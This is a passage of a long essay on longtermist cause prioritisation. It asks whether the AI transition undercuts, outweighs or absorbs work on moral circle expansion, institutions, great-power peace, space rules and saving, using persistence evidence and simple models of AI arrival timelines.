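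Beckstead thinks later generations could usually fix whatever is wrong with their world, but they might not see that anything was wrong if their values had changed.

*The Case for Strong Longtermism* argues that improving the quality of the future doesn't depend on the disputed view that it is good to create more happy people. Many people will exist either way, and the aim is to make their lives better. Yet the only example Greaves and MacAskill work through is superintelligence. A footnote also mentions the values the world converges on and the risk of a totalitarian world government.

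The standard arguments for longtermism need to show only that at least one option has very large long-run benefits, not that many do. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney distinguish the minimal view these arguments support from a more expansive one with many worthwhile priorities, and they leave open which is more plausible.

MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) assesses a change by its significance, its persistence and its contingency, meaning whether it would have happened anyway. He compares society to molten glass that people can still shape but that may soon set. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) identifies three contentious claims in this argument: that society is fairly malleable now, that people can shape its future values, and that history moves from "early plasticity" to "later rigidity". AI is one of MacAskill's main reasons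 to expect that rigidity. Without AI, the case for changing values depends much more on how long such changes last.

### How long deliberate change lasts

MacAskill's main historical case is the British campaign against slavery, which he uses to learn what makes people widen their moral concern (HistPhil 2023). The historian Christopher Brown told 80,000 Hours that people questioned slavery in many civilisations, but no lasting or successful moral campaign against it existed before the British one of the 1700s. If abolition had been inevitable, we would expect several societies to have started such a campaign independently.

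This is decent evidence that abolition was not bound to happen when it did. It is weaker evidence that abolition would never have happened, because the British campaign influenced societies around the world, and we can see little of what they would have done without it by 1900 or 2000.

The campaigners also had help from events that nobody planned for their benefit. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown argues that the American Revolution created the conditions for the movement but did not cause it. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* objects that MacAskill credits moral campaigners and passes over revolution, war and payments to slaveowners. A modern funder can pay for campaigning but can hardly arrange those other events.

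We have better numbers for ordinary laws. In *How long do policy changes matter*, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff summarises his study of more than 800 policies that US states have put to close referendums since 1900. He compared those that barely passed with those that barely failed, which should otherwise be much alike. A hundred years later, just under 80% of the narrow winners were in place, compared with just under 40% of the narrow losers, many of which had passed at a later attempt. Charities typically assumed that winning such a vote kept a policy in place for about five extra years, but Freitas-Groff thinks the average is probably at least 100.

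Freitas-Groff found no sign that voters came to like the policies more. They mostly stopped thinking about them, and a neglected law tends to stay as it is. Policies that affected more people or got more news coverage were less likely to last, so victories in famous controversies may be less durable. A law can also stay in force long after it stops mattering, and he mentions transformative AI as something that could cause this. He guesses that cultural changes don't last as long as policy changes, but he is very unsure.

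The effects of other political choices also vary in how long they last. *Longterm consequences of election results* reports that a US district that narrowly elects one party is more likely than not to have a representative from that party a decade later. For the Senate and the lower chambers of state legislatures, the effect is still there after three decades. Constitutions can last longer, but most don't. According to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014), Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found that only 14 of about 900 national constitutions had lasted 100 years. Jones, a law lecturer, counted 95 constitutions in Western Europe, the United States and Canada, with an average life of 43 years.

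Some cultural effects seem to last for centuries. Sevilla (2021), in *Persistence*, checked seven studies that MacAskill was considering for his book, including one on whether medieval persecution of Jews predicts Nazi violence and one on whether ploughing shaped gender roles. On average, a one-standard-deviation difference in the historical event went with a 0.28-standard-deviation difference in the modern outcome. The estimates from natural experiments, which are better evidence of cause and effect, averaged 0.11.

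Sevilla calls this moderate evidence. He couldn't rule out that some of the correlations arise because neighbouring places resemble each other, and he thinks it is an open question whether such effects fade or grow. Broadstreet's *Time-varying persistence* warns that the answer can depend on when researchers measure the outcome. A more basic limit is that medieval mobs and early ploughmen weren't trying to shape attitudes centuries later, so the studies show that the past can matter for a long time, but not that people can steer its effects.

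Communist revolutionaries tried to steer the future toward a distant utopia. *The Base Rate of Longtermism Is Bad* calls the result a total failure that plausibly killed nearly 100 million people. Marxism changed the course of history, and Beckstead lists it among events that could have gone otherwise, but the revolutionaries were wrong about which direction they were pushing in.

So a well-chosen reform may last for decades or perhaps a century, which is far short of the timescales longtermists care about. If the 40-point gap between narrow winners and narrow losers kept shrinking to 40% of its size every century, it would be about 0.01 points after 1,000 years. Freitas-Groff expects it to fade more slowly, but his data stop at 100 years.

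Most forecasts put the AI transition within a century, so a reform won this decade has a fair chance of still being in place when it happens. If the transition makes some laws and values permanent, reforms that would otherwise fade could have very long-lasting effects because of AI, even though the people who win them never work on it.

### Five candidates

For any proposed way of improving the long run, we can ask whether it pays off before AI arrives, whether its effects would survive the transition, whether it changes how the transition goes, and whether it matters if AI comes slowly or not at all. The answers differ a good deal:

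| | Pays off before AI? | Survives the transition? | Changes the transition? | Matters if AI is slow or never comes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widening moral concern | Yes, for animals alive now | Perhaps, through laws, attitudes and AI training text | Probably somewhat | Yes, though the effects may fade |
| Democratic and international institutions | Yes | Only if they still bind whoever controls AI | Yes | Yes, with regular repair |
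| Peace between great powers | Yes, every year without a war | It may not need to | Yes, perhaps a great deal | Yes |
| Rules for space | Hardly | Only if someone can enforce them | Perhaps | Yes, but there is more time to get them right |
| Saving for later | No | Only if money still buys influence | Only if the fund pays out in time | Yes, most of all |

### Widening moral concern

Anthis and Paez (2021), in *Moral circle expansion*, argue that people should prioritize widening humanity's moral circle, the set of beings whose interests it takes seriously, ideally to include every being that can feel. If the future contains astronomical numbers of animals or digital minds, ignoring their interests could be among the worst things that ever happen. Anthis and Paez present evidence that concern for one excluded group makes concern for others easier. The earlier essay *Why I prioritize moral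 circle expansion* tentatively ranks this work above preventing extinction, because it reduces the risk that future lives go badly rather than the risk that there are few of them.

Beckstead disagreed. He thought suffering on factory farms was extremely important by ordinary standards, but that reducing it did very little to shape the far future. He wrote this in 2013, long before millions of people were giving instructions to AI systems trained on human writing.

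Suppose campaigners win a ban on cages for hens. Journalists debate it, lawyers write about what animals are owed, and some people come to think a hen's interests count. Some of those arguments end up in AI training data, and some of those people later decide what AI systems should do. If AI becomes as powerful as longtermists expect, much of the campaign's effect on the far future will pass through AI, even though none of the campaigners works on it. Testing whether a model recommends cruel farming methods, by contrast, would be work about AI.

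Clatterbuck and her colleagues explain why the campaign would still matter if alignment were solved. An AI that does what most people want might make factory farming cheaper and much larger, because most people currently buy its products. Ordinary animal advocacy tries to change what people want.

The influence might also outlast today's models. In Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, James Tillman argues that training data, company habits, users' habits and public expectations could carry today's rules for AI behaviour into far more capable systems. That is a reason to think the current period matters, but it isn't evidence of how much a cage ban affects any model.

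*The hidden complexity of “moral circles”* warns that trying to include a neglected group can provoke a backlash that makes the effort useless or even harmful. If there is no AI transition, what remains is the benefit to animals alive now, which may be large, and a law that might last a century.

### Is the convergence too convenient?

Clatterbuck and her colleagues argue more generally that work on other causes can improve the AI transition. Better climate prospects might make countries more cooperative, while energy infrastructure, fair governments and ways of sharing wealth would help people benefit from AI. This is plausible, but by this reasoning almost any charity could claim to be helping with the AI transition.

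We should be suspicious when a project chosen for one reason turns out to be the best project for a completely different reason. A commenter on *Why I prioritize moral circle expansion* applied this to animal charities, arguing that if the far future depends on whether the people who build AI care about animals, then starting a petting zoo at DeepMind looks better than a broad campaign to abolish factory farming. The commenter thought there may be excellent ways to help the far future through animal advocacy, but that they should look quite different from the ones that help the most animals soon.

 

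A cage ban chosen from a hundred possible campaigns because it helps the most hens is unlikely to be the campaign that most affects AI, unless the same feature makes a campaign good at both. Less hostility between nuclear powers, for example, both lowers the chance of war and makes agreements on AI easier. The link between barn design and the values of a future AI is much weaker.

The worry counts against any charity that takes AI seriously but changes nothing, though it doesn't save the strongest version of subsumption. An animal group that believed its own argument would probably spend more on reaching AI developers, on the treatment of digital minds and on what people write about animals, and perhaps less on the quickest reforms to win.

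### Democratic and international institutions

Working courts and elections benefit people long before transformative AI arrives. Whether they survive the transition depends on whether they still constrain the people who control AI. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that even established democracies are at risk of AI-enabled power grabs. Stefan Torges points out in another Forethought paper that governments will use AI in the military, intelligence and policing, areas where legislatures already see the least of what governments do.

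Some of the remedies are about AI, such as buying critical systems from several independent suppliers. Others are older, such as oversight by different branches of government and a stronger civil society, both of which Torges recommends. A legislature that can't supervise its intelligence agencies now probably won't manage it once they run on AI, so supporting democracy in general helps with the transition. But a reform that assumes officials will always be human may fail when it is needed most.

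Longtermists might also want some institutions to be temporary. Because AI could make a bad agreement permanent, *How to Make the Future Better* recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should expire after 19 years. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began under interim agreements. Negotiations on permanent terms started five years later, and the terms took effect four years after that. MacAskill reports that the temporary arrangement helped persuade other countries to join the United States.

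If transformative AI never arrives, the history of constitutions suggests that people would have to rebuild their institutions every few generations. That work would still be valuable, but it would be hard to trace the effects of any one reform into the far future.

### Peace between great powers

If the great powers avoid war and trust each other a little during the AI transition, that may be enough to have long-run effects, even if the peace doesn't last for thousands of years. Timing matters more here than persistence, so the evidence that most political changes fade is less of a problem.

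In MacAskill's example of what trust might allow, the United States could promise to limit how much new power generation it builds each year and keep the promise, and China could then do the same. Each could respond if the other cheated, so the arrangement might hold for as long as both preferred slower change. Two governments on the edge of war would be much less likely to try it.

He considers a joint AI project that includes China extremely infeasible in the present political climate, but notes that political climates change. Britain and France became allies in the early 1900s after centuries of wars, South Korea and Japan grew closer in the 1960s, and Egypt and Israel became strategic partners in the late 1970s. These cases show that hostile countries can reconcile fairly quickly, but not that a foundation or a think tank can make it happen. A reconciliation ten years before the transition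 might also be over by the time the transition starts.

Peace work also has the clearest way to affect the far future without going through AI, since it could prevent a war that ended civilisation. On Ord's estimates, this effect is small if transformative AI arrives soon and grows the longer it takes. The terms of the peace matter too. In the world-government example from *Beyond Existential Risk*, people gain safety but end up with a permanently worse society.

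### Rules for space

Space rules would have little practical use before AI arrives. MacAskill thinks the relevant governments and companies don't seriously discuss rules for large-scale expansion into space, presumably because they consider such expansion extremely unlikely within 10 to 30 years. That makes the rules easier to influence now. The Outer Space Treaty refers to "the Moon and other celestial bodies", although the other bodies in the solar system contain vastly more resources than the Moon. MacAskill suggests adding a clause to new laws that would make travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement, and thinks this might meet little resistance. Rules could also be written to take effect only once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's.

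The rules would need someone to enforce them. In Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe*, Oscar Delaney and Mia Taylor argue that no central authority could punish violations across millions of light years after the fact. They propose that every probe carry a superintelligent AI to enforce a narrow set of laws, and they acknowledge that this would bring pervasive surveillance and the risk that identical enforcers all fail in the same way. If they are right, lasting space law depends on AI, even if the people who write it don't consider AI.

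Space rules might affect the transition by stopping one country from taking everything. Jordan Stone, Avi Parrack and Fin Moorhouse, also at Forethought, estimate about an 85% chance that growth in space gives the first mover a large but recoverable lead, and about a 5% chance that it enables a decisive advantage. A 5% chance of one country dominating the world is worth some effort to reduce, though we can't tell from their figures how much a treaty would reduce it.

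Without AI, people would probably settle space much more slowly, and later governments would have many chances to change the rules. Of the five causes, this one is urgent mainly because of AI.

### Saving for later

A longtermist who doubts all these projects could invest the money until a better one comes along. *Why haven't we seen a promising longtermist intervention yet* argues that longtermists have yet to produce an idea that is promising, new and ready to act on. Requiring novelty seems too strict, since an old idea can still be good, but anyone who agrees with the paper has a reason to save.

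Greaves and MacAskill suggest a fund that pays out whenever it finds a good enough opportunity to benefit the far future. Shares and housing returned about 7% a year after inflation between 1870 and 2015. Greaves and MacAskill expect lower returns in future, but point out that even a 90% chance that someone misuses the fund within a century amounts to a risk of only about 2% a year.

At a 7% annual return, $1 million becomes about $868 million in a century. If there is a 10% chance that the fund is still in good hands after that century, its expected value is about $87 million. But if AI arrives in 12 years and the money has to be spent by then, the same assumptions give an expected value of only about $1.7 million. Nearly all the advantage of waiting to spend comes from scenarios where the important decisions are far off.

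Some funds and institutions have lasted for centuries. Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia in 1790, to be paid out partly after 100 years and fully after 200. By 1990 Boston's share had grown to almost $5 million and Philadelphia's to $2.3 million. King's School in Canterbury dates from 597. Greaves and MacAskill don't know of large numbers of similar funds that failed, so they think 2% a year is a cautious estimate of the risk of failure. But no fund has been through anything like the AI transition, which might make investors enormously rich or might leave a fund with money but no decisions to influence.

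### What has to be true without AI

Without AI, most of these causes would need something else to stop their effects from fading. Longer lives, space settlement or a single world government might do that, though probably later. A reform passed now would have to last until then. If it followed the pattern of the referendums, it would keep a 40-point advantage after one century and about 16 points or more after two. It could therefore still be worth a good deal if one of these developments came in 2200, but very little if none came until 4000.

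Some moral changes may last on their own because people don't go back on them. No country has returned to legal slavery on the old scale since abolition spread. If widening moral concern usually works this way, a campaign for animals could shape the far future without help from AI. But the evidence is a single change over about two centuries, and it may have lasted partly because the world was also getting richer and needed less forced labour.

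Preventing a war that would end civilisation has a lasting effect because extinction is permanent. But its long-run value depends on the world becoming much safer later, which many longtermists expect aligned AI to bring about. Saving money to spend later makes sense only if the best opportunities are still to come and the fund's managers stay honest until then. Someone who accepts these assumptions has longtermist reasons to fund work unrelated to AI, and those reasons get stronger the longer transformative AI takes to arrive.

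## How much does the argument depend on AI arriving soon?

People who say that AI subsumes the other causes often treat three assumptions as one: that transformative AI is near, that it will change the world quickly once it exists, and that people can do more about it now than later. Each can be true without the others. Someone might expect transformative AI by 2028 but think hospitals and courts will need twenty years to use it. Someone else might not expect it until 2060 but think it will cause upheaval within months. A third person might expect it very soon and conclude that it is too late to influence, which is a reason to work on something else.

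Undercutting requires AI to be both near and fast, because a project loses its value only if the upheaval comes before the project's benefits. Outweighing depends more on whether AI work does a lot of good now than on when AI arrives. Absorbing requires only that AI could plausibly arrive during the lifetime of whatever people are building.

### A simple model of the wait

The simplest model gives AI the same chance of arriving every year. If m is the median wait, the chance that AI has still not arrived after T years is

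2^(−T/m)

because that chance halves every m years. This is 1 − q in the notation used earlier, where q was the chance that AI arrives before a project pays off. A project that pays off in ten years has a 25% chance of finishing first if the median wait is 5 years, since two halvings fit into the ten years. The chance is 63% if the median wait is 15 years and 87% if it is 50.

| Project pays off in | Median wait of 5 years | 15 years | 50 years |
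|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 66% | 87% | 96% |
| 10 years | 25% | 63% | 87% |
| 30 years | 2% | 25% | 66% |

Even if the median wait for transformative AI is five years, a project that pays off in three years loses only a third of its value. Insecticide-treated bed nets lose less than a third, because they last about three years and protect people from the first night. A thirty-year research programme loses nearly all its value, unless AI makes its results more useful.

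Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, about 12 years away. A funder who treats that date as certain would consider every ten-year project safe and every fifteen-year project worthless. If the funder keeps the same median but assumes that AI has the same chance of arriving each year until it does, a ten-year project has a 56% chance of finishing first and a fifteen-year project has a 42% chance. The fifteen-year project is then the better choice if its payoff is more than a third larger.

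The median arrival time alone isn't enough to plan with either. Someone who gives equal weight to a forecast with a 5-year median and one with a 50-year median has an overall median of 13 years. A thirty-year project then has a 34% chance of finishing before AI arrives, compared with 20% under a single forecast with a 13-year median. Slow projects get most of their value from the possibility that AI takes a very long time, and the median doesn't show how likely that is.

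Ord applied this reasoning to his own plans. He used to think there wasn't time to write another book, since a book needs about five years to have much effect. But he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at 1 in 5, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. He guesses that when someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to have its effect, it is still the best option about half the time after accounting for when AI might arrive.

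### What forecasters expect in late 2026

Forecasts now run from next year to the middle of the century. The earliest come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

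Three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, had given the superhuman researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI causes about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and his colleagues translated this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, an acceleration that large had less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

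Their simple extrapolations predict a superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028, and their full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gives dates as early as February 2027. These methods agree partly because several use the same recent evidence from one company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. METR also acknowledges that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations.

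Some people in the field expect similar dates. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In November, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within the next three years, according to Forbes Australia. OpenAI's date is a target rather than a forecast, and companies set targets partly to attract staff and investors. Christiano's warning implies that he thinks very capable AI could well arrive within three years, but it doesn't include a median date.

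A much larger panel expects a longer wait. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel's AI experts gave an 80% chance that most panel members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, their median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The median for superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, was 2047. The forecasts use a demanding definition of AGI, under which AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

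The same panel of experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter as much as agriculture or more, which is close to what "transformative AI" means.

The gap between 2027 and 2050 comes partly from different definitions. An AI company might replace its researchers years before AI can outdo good lawyers and accountants at nearly all their tasks, and before most of a panel agrees that it can. The panel also answered in April and May, before METR's assessment and AI's results on famous mathematical problems this autumn. But the gap is too wide for definitions alone to explain. Lifland and his colleagues expect automated research to speed up everything that follows, whereas a median of 2050 makes sense only if something slows progress down.

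### How earlier forecasts fared

Most forecasters underestimated AI progress over the past 18 months. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, scored forecasts by superforecasters, researchers, company leaders and himself. He had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would not solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. In November 2026, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems.

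Superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than experts did, which weakens the usual argument for trusting them over people in the field. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they promised something in six months, expecting it in six to 18 months would have been a good forecast.

The forecasts of people with the shortest timelines have been less steady. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, then to the end of 2029 by that August. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated that progress on measurable quantities had run at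 about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and later raised this to about 75%.

The scenario was too fast, but closer than most of its critics would have guessed. A funder who had rebuilt a programme around Kokotajlo's median would have had to rebuild it several more times within two years. Kokotajlo's beliefs changed much less than the shifts in his median suggest. In early 2026, Ord used one of Kokotajlo's distributions to calculate a 28% chance that AI better than top human experts arrives in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later still. Planning only for the next term, the most likely one, would ignore almost two thirds of the probability.

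AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which tracks the most prominent public predictions, seems to contradict Todd. By September, five of its 11 predictions had been settled, and only one had come true. The other four failed by their deadlines. Geoffrey Hinton had said radiologists would soon be obsolete, Dario Amodei of Anthropic that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

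Five predictions chosen for their prominence are a poor sample. Still, three of the four that failed were about AI doing people's jobs, while most of the forecasts that turned out too cautious were about how AI would perform on tests. People underestimated AI's abilities and overestimated how quickly it would change work, which is some evidence for treating the arrival of AI and its effects as separate questions.

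### From arrival to effects

Most firms haven't changed much yet. Fortune reported in December 2026 that a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to a Census Bureau survey. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, only 37% of companies saw any effect on their operating profit, no more than before. According to Todd, AI helped with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, a small share, though more than the 4% most forecasters had expected. He also found that forecasters were right not to expect large effects on employment or economic output by now.

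The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that this gap will persist. In their view, inventing a capability, turning it into a useful product and getting people to reorganise their work around it are separate processes, and the last can go only as fast as institutions change. Their best-known example is electricity, from which factories gained little for decades because they first had to be redesigned around many small motors instead of one big steam engine. They accept that AI may be important, as electricity was, but expect its effects to take decades.

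If they are right, undercutting matters much less even if AI arrives soon. Suppose the median wait is 5 years, and that AI then needs another 5 years to reach a field such as health care in poor countries. A ten-year project in that field finishes first as long as AI doesn't arrive in the first 5 years, so its chance of finishing first rises from 25% to 50%. If AI instead needs 10 years to reach the field, the project always finishes in time.

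We can't yet tell who is right from the slow adoption figures, because both Narayanan and Kapoor and the AI Futures Project would expect most firms in 2026 to be making modest use of AI. They disagree about whether AI's largest effects have to wait until ordinary firms adopt it. Lifland and his colleagues expect AI companies to use AI to improve AI, and these companies adopt their own tools quickly. If METR's estimate is roughly correct, AI is already having a large effect in the industry where adoption matters most to their argument.

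Some dangers don't depend on widespread adoption either. An AI takeover or an AI-assisted coup would require AI only in a few powerful places, such as a leading laboratory or an army. Slow adoption therefore protects the value of a clinic-building programme much less against AI that goes badly wrong than against AI that works well and spreads gradually.

In 1951, Bertrand Russell predicted that the century would end in human extinction, barbarism or a single world government. The atomic bomb was already six years old, so he had no doubt about when the technology would arrive. He was still badly wrong about what would follow, even though he knew far more about the bomb than anyone now knows about transformative AI.

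But we should be careful about inferring much from one forecast, which people remember because it failed. Nobody would be around to discuss it if the first of his three possibilities had come true, and the world avoided nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis partly by luck. Governments also took warnings like his seriously, and some of what kept the peace, such as arms control, was a response to them. And nuclear weapons serve mainly as a deterrent, whereas people use AI constantly and it may help build its own successors. Russell's mistake is a good reason to doubt anyone who lists only two or three ways the transition could end, but it is much weaker evidence about how fast the transition will be.

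### Is the date a choice?

The model above treats the arrival of AI as an event outside human control, like an earthquake. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) object to this habit, which they call technological determinism, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They write for AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that works on the effects of automated systems. They argue that people go from saying AGI might be built to assuming it will be, and then fit every other policy around it, so that citizens no longer get to decide whether to build AGI or who controls it.

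They have a point, since the forecasts depend on what people decide. Lifland and his colleagues assume no deliberate slowdown, and they argue urgently for a pause. In the simple model, a policy that halved the yearly chance of AI arriving would roughly double the median wait. If the median rose from 5 years to about 10, a ten-year project's chance of finishing before AI arrives would rise from 25% to about 50%. Slowing AI down would therefore be an unusual kind of AI work, because it would preserve the value of slow projects in every other cause by giving them more time.

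The charge fits some longtermists better than others. Loi and his colleagues cite MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument that business as usual would require current AI trends to stop. That argument is about what happens if nobody intervenes, and it would be wrong if the trends stopped for any reason, including a government decision.

Their second complaint is about false precision. We can estimate a coin's chance of landing heads from many tosses, whereas a survey about AGI collects personal judgements about something that has never happened. They also think longtermists favour risks with short, easily modelled causes. As an alternative, they describe a chain in which human rights violations weaken democracy, the weakened democracy can't coordinate, and society therefore fails to deal with an existential threat.

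Timelines matter even though they are uncertain. A funder who refuses to estimate when AI will arrive and continues a thirty-year programme is acting as if the wait will probably be long. The table at the start of this section is useful without a precise estimate, because a three-year project keeps most of its value in every column and only the slow projects depend heavily on the date. Much of AlgorithmWatch's work, such as investigating discrimination by algorithms or testing election safeguards, has its effects within a few years, so short timelines do little to weaken the case for it. Whether that work matters as much as preventing extinction is a separate disagreement about ethics.

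### Should effort go where it counts most?

Even people who think transformative AI is probably decades away sometimes argue for acting as if it were near. If it comes in two years, few people will have worked on making it safe, so each person's work matters more. They also know more about the AI systems, companies and politicians involved than they could about those of 2045. And if AI takeover is more likely when AI comes quickly, there is more risk to reduce.

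This kind of reasoning can change priorities a lot. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to AI arriving within three years, 40% to three to ten years, and 40% to later. If a year of work counts three times as much in the earliest case as in the middle one, and a third as much in the latest, the earliest case gets 53% of the weight in her decisions and the latest gets 12%. If work counts only 1.5 times as much in the earliest case as in the other two, which count equally, the earliest gets 27% and the latest 36%. Her conclusion depends more on these multipliers than on her forecast, and nobody has measured them.

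In a January 2026 Forethought research note, MacAskill and Mia Taylor argue that people who favour short timelines usually count only one of the two things that determine the value of their work. As in MacAskill's V = S × F model, the gain from reducing takeover risk depends on how good the future would be without a takeover, and the gain from improving the future depends on the chance of avoiding one. They ask how both change with when AI arrives. If it arrives soon, society will have had less time to prepare for the other problems it brings, such as a small group seizing power or people locking in values they chose in a hurry, so the future saved by preventing a takeover might be worse.

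They separately estimated how good the future would be without a takeover for different dates at which AI might fully automate AI research. Each estimate is roughly the chance of a near-best outcome.

| AI research automated by the end of | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

On Taylor's numbers, someone should focus on the 2027 case only if she could reduce takeover risk by at least 29% more there than in the 2035 case, and on MacAskill's numbers, the threshold is 54%. Taylor and MacAskill think researchers and policy experts who can start immediately may well meet it. But it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in a year or two, so they advise funders working on takeover to focus on a date closer to 2035.

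For work on the quality of the future, they tentatively recommend focusing on scenarios where AI arrives as late as 2045. They think takeover is less likely if AI arrives later, so improving the quality of the future is more likely to matter. They aren't sure whether such improvements would be easier or harder to make by then.

These estimates are rough. The two authors differ about fourfold on how good a 2035 future would be, describe many of their inputs as "illegible guesses", and say they might have ranked 2027 highest on another day. Before the exercise, they expected the future to be better the later AI arrived. They changed their minds partly because they think China becomes more likely to lead in AI over time, and that extreme concentration of power is much more likely if it does. A reader who doesn't share that judgement could end up favouring later dates.

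A later transition would also leave more time for the effort to grow. Effective altruism has grown by about 10–25% a year. If the people and money devoted to the transition grew at that rate from 2027 to 2035, they would increase two- to sixfold. MacAskill adds that people would understand the problem better by then, whereas on very short timelines everyone would understand very little.

However, governments and companies would also be spending more on AI safety by 2035, so each extra researcher might add less. Many people in AI safety now have influence through working at or alongside the leading AI companies. They would probably lose some of it if governments took over AI projects or the lead passed to China.

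One reader of Ord's essay gave another defense of the focus on short timelines, arguing that work aimed at them usually remains useful if AI takes longer, while work aimed at long timelines is less often useful if AI comes soon. This seems right for training researchers or testing models, but less so for plans that depend on present political and commercial conditions. Ord points out that if AI arrives in 2035, the United States will have a president nobody can now name, and the leading companies and the balance between the United States and China may have changed. Anyone who compromised their values to please the people in charge in 2026 may have gained nothing by then.

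The dispute matters for the other causes because most of them, such as improving institutions, widening moral concern and writing rules for space, aim to improve the future rather than prevent an AI takeover. Work on these causes is most valuable if AI arrives late. The leverage argument is strongest for the fairly small group of people who can do useful work on takeover right away. It gives a specialist in international law little reason to drop a ten-year project and retrain.

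### If AI doesn't come this decade

The simple model assumes that the yearly chance of AI arriving stays the same, but MacAskill thinks it would probably fall. AI has advanced quickly partly because companies have spent far more on it every year, and that growth can't continue once AI takes up as much of the economy as it feasibly can. He sees a reasonable chance that AI still won't be better than humans after another decade of such growth. If so, the yearly chance would drop a lot, and timelines would become much longer.

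Suppose, for illustration, that transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving each year for the next ten years, which leaves a 35% probability that it hasn't arrived by the end of that period. If the yearly chance stays at 10%, the median wait after that is under seven more years. If it falls to 2%, the median wait is about 34 more years. A thirty-year project that starts today has a 4% chance of finishing before AI arrives in the first case and 23% in the second, although the two forecasts are identical for the first ten years.

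After a drop like that, longtermists who had closed every slow programme during the 2020s because AI seemed close would face a long wait without the experts and institutions they needed. Keeping some slow work going hedges against this, and it would cost little compared with rebuilding a field. MacAskill describes his focus on the transition as a plan for the next five years, after which he'll reassess.

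The undercutting argument fails if timelines are long. With a median wait of 50 years, a ten-year project has an 87% chance of finishing before AI arrives, and a thirty-year project has a 66% chance. If timelines are short, the argument holds only for slow projects whose benefits AI would replace or wipe out, and it doesn't hold for all of those if AI takes years to reach their field.

With long timelines, the claim that AI outweighs other causes may still hold, but in a weaker form. In the earlier pandemic example, a longer wait for AI made it much easier for pandemic work to match the value of AI work. Work on today's AI systems is also more likely to be obsolete by the time it matters. Someone with long timelines who still puts AI first has to believe that some present AI work, such as training people or setting early rules, will keep its value for decades.

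Absorbing depends least on AI arriving soon, because many of the things longtermists build are meant to last. If the median wait is 50 years, there is a 75% chance that transformative AI arrives within a century. Anyone drafting a constitution, a treaty on space or a law meant to be in force in 2100 therefore has reason to ask how it would work in a world with transformative AI, even if she doesn't expect to live to see one.

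## If other causes keep their value, is AI work still worth more?

A longtermist can agree that bed nets, arms treaties and pandemic defences keep most of their value as AI arrives and still put all her effort into AI because she thinks it does more good there. Siméon Campos argued for something close to this in 2022, saying that about 95% of longtermists who put impact first should work on AI or on things that will influence it for the better.

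### Can anyone be neutral about AI?

Campos reasoned that people who care about the far future want humanity to survive, and want whatever they value, such as knowledge or happy lives, to grow as fast and as early as possible. Superintelligence affects both. It might kill everyone, be misaligned but harmless, or be aligned and enormously speed up the growth of good things. He concluded that it was difficult to be "AI-neutral", because no other cause has stakes as high.

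The argument about growth is weaker than the one about survival. Campos compared growth to Covid, where small differences in how fast the virus spread led to huge differences in cases. But an epidemic slows when it runs out of people to infect, and growth presumably slows when there is little left to invent and nowhere new to settle. If civilisation then lasts a million years, reaching that point a year earlier adds only about a millionth to its value.

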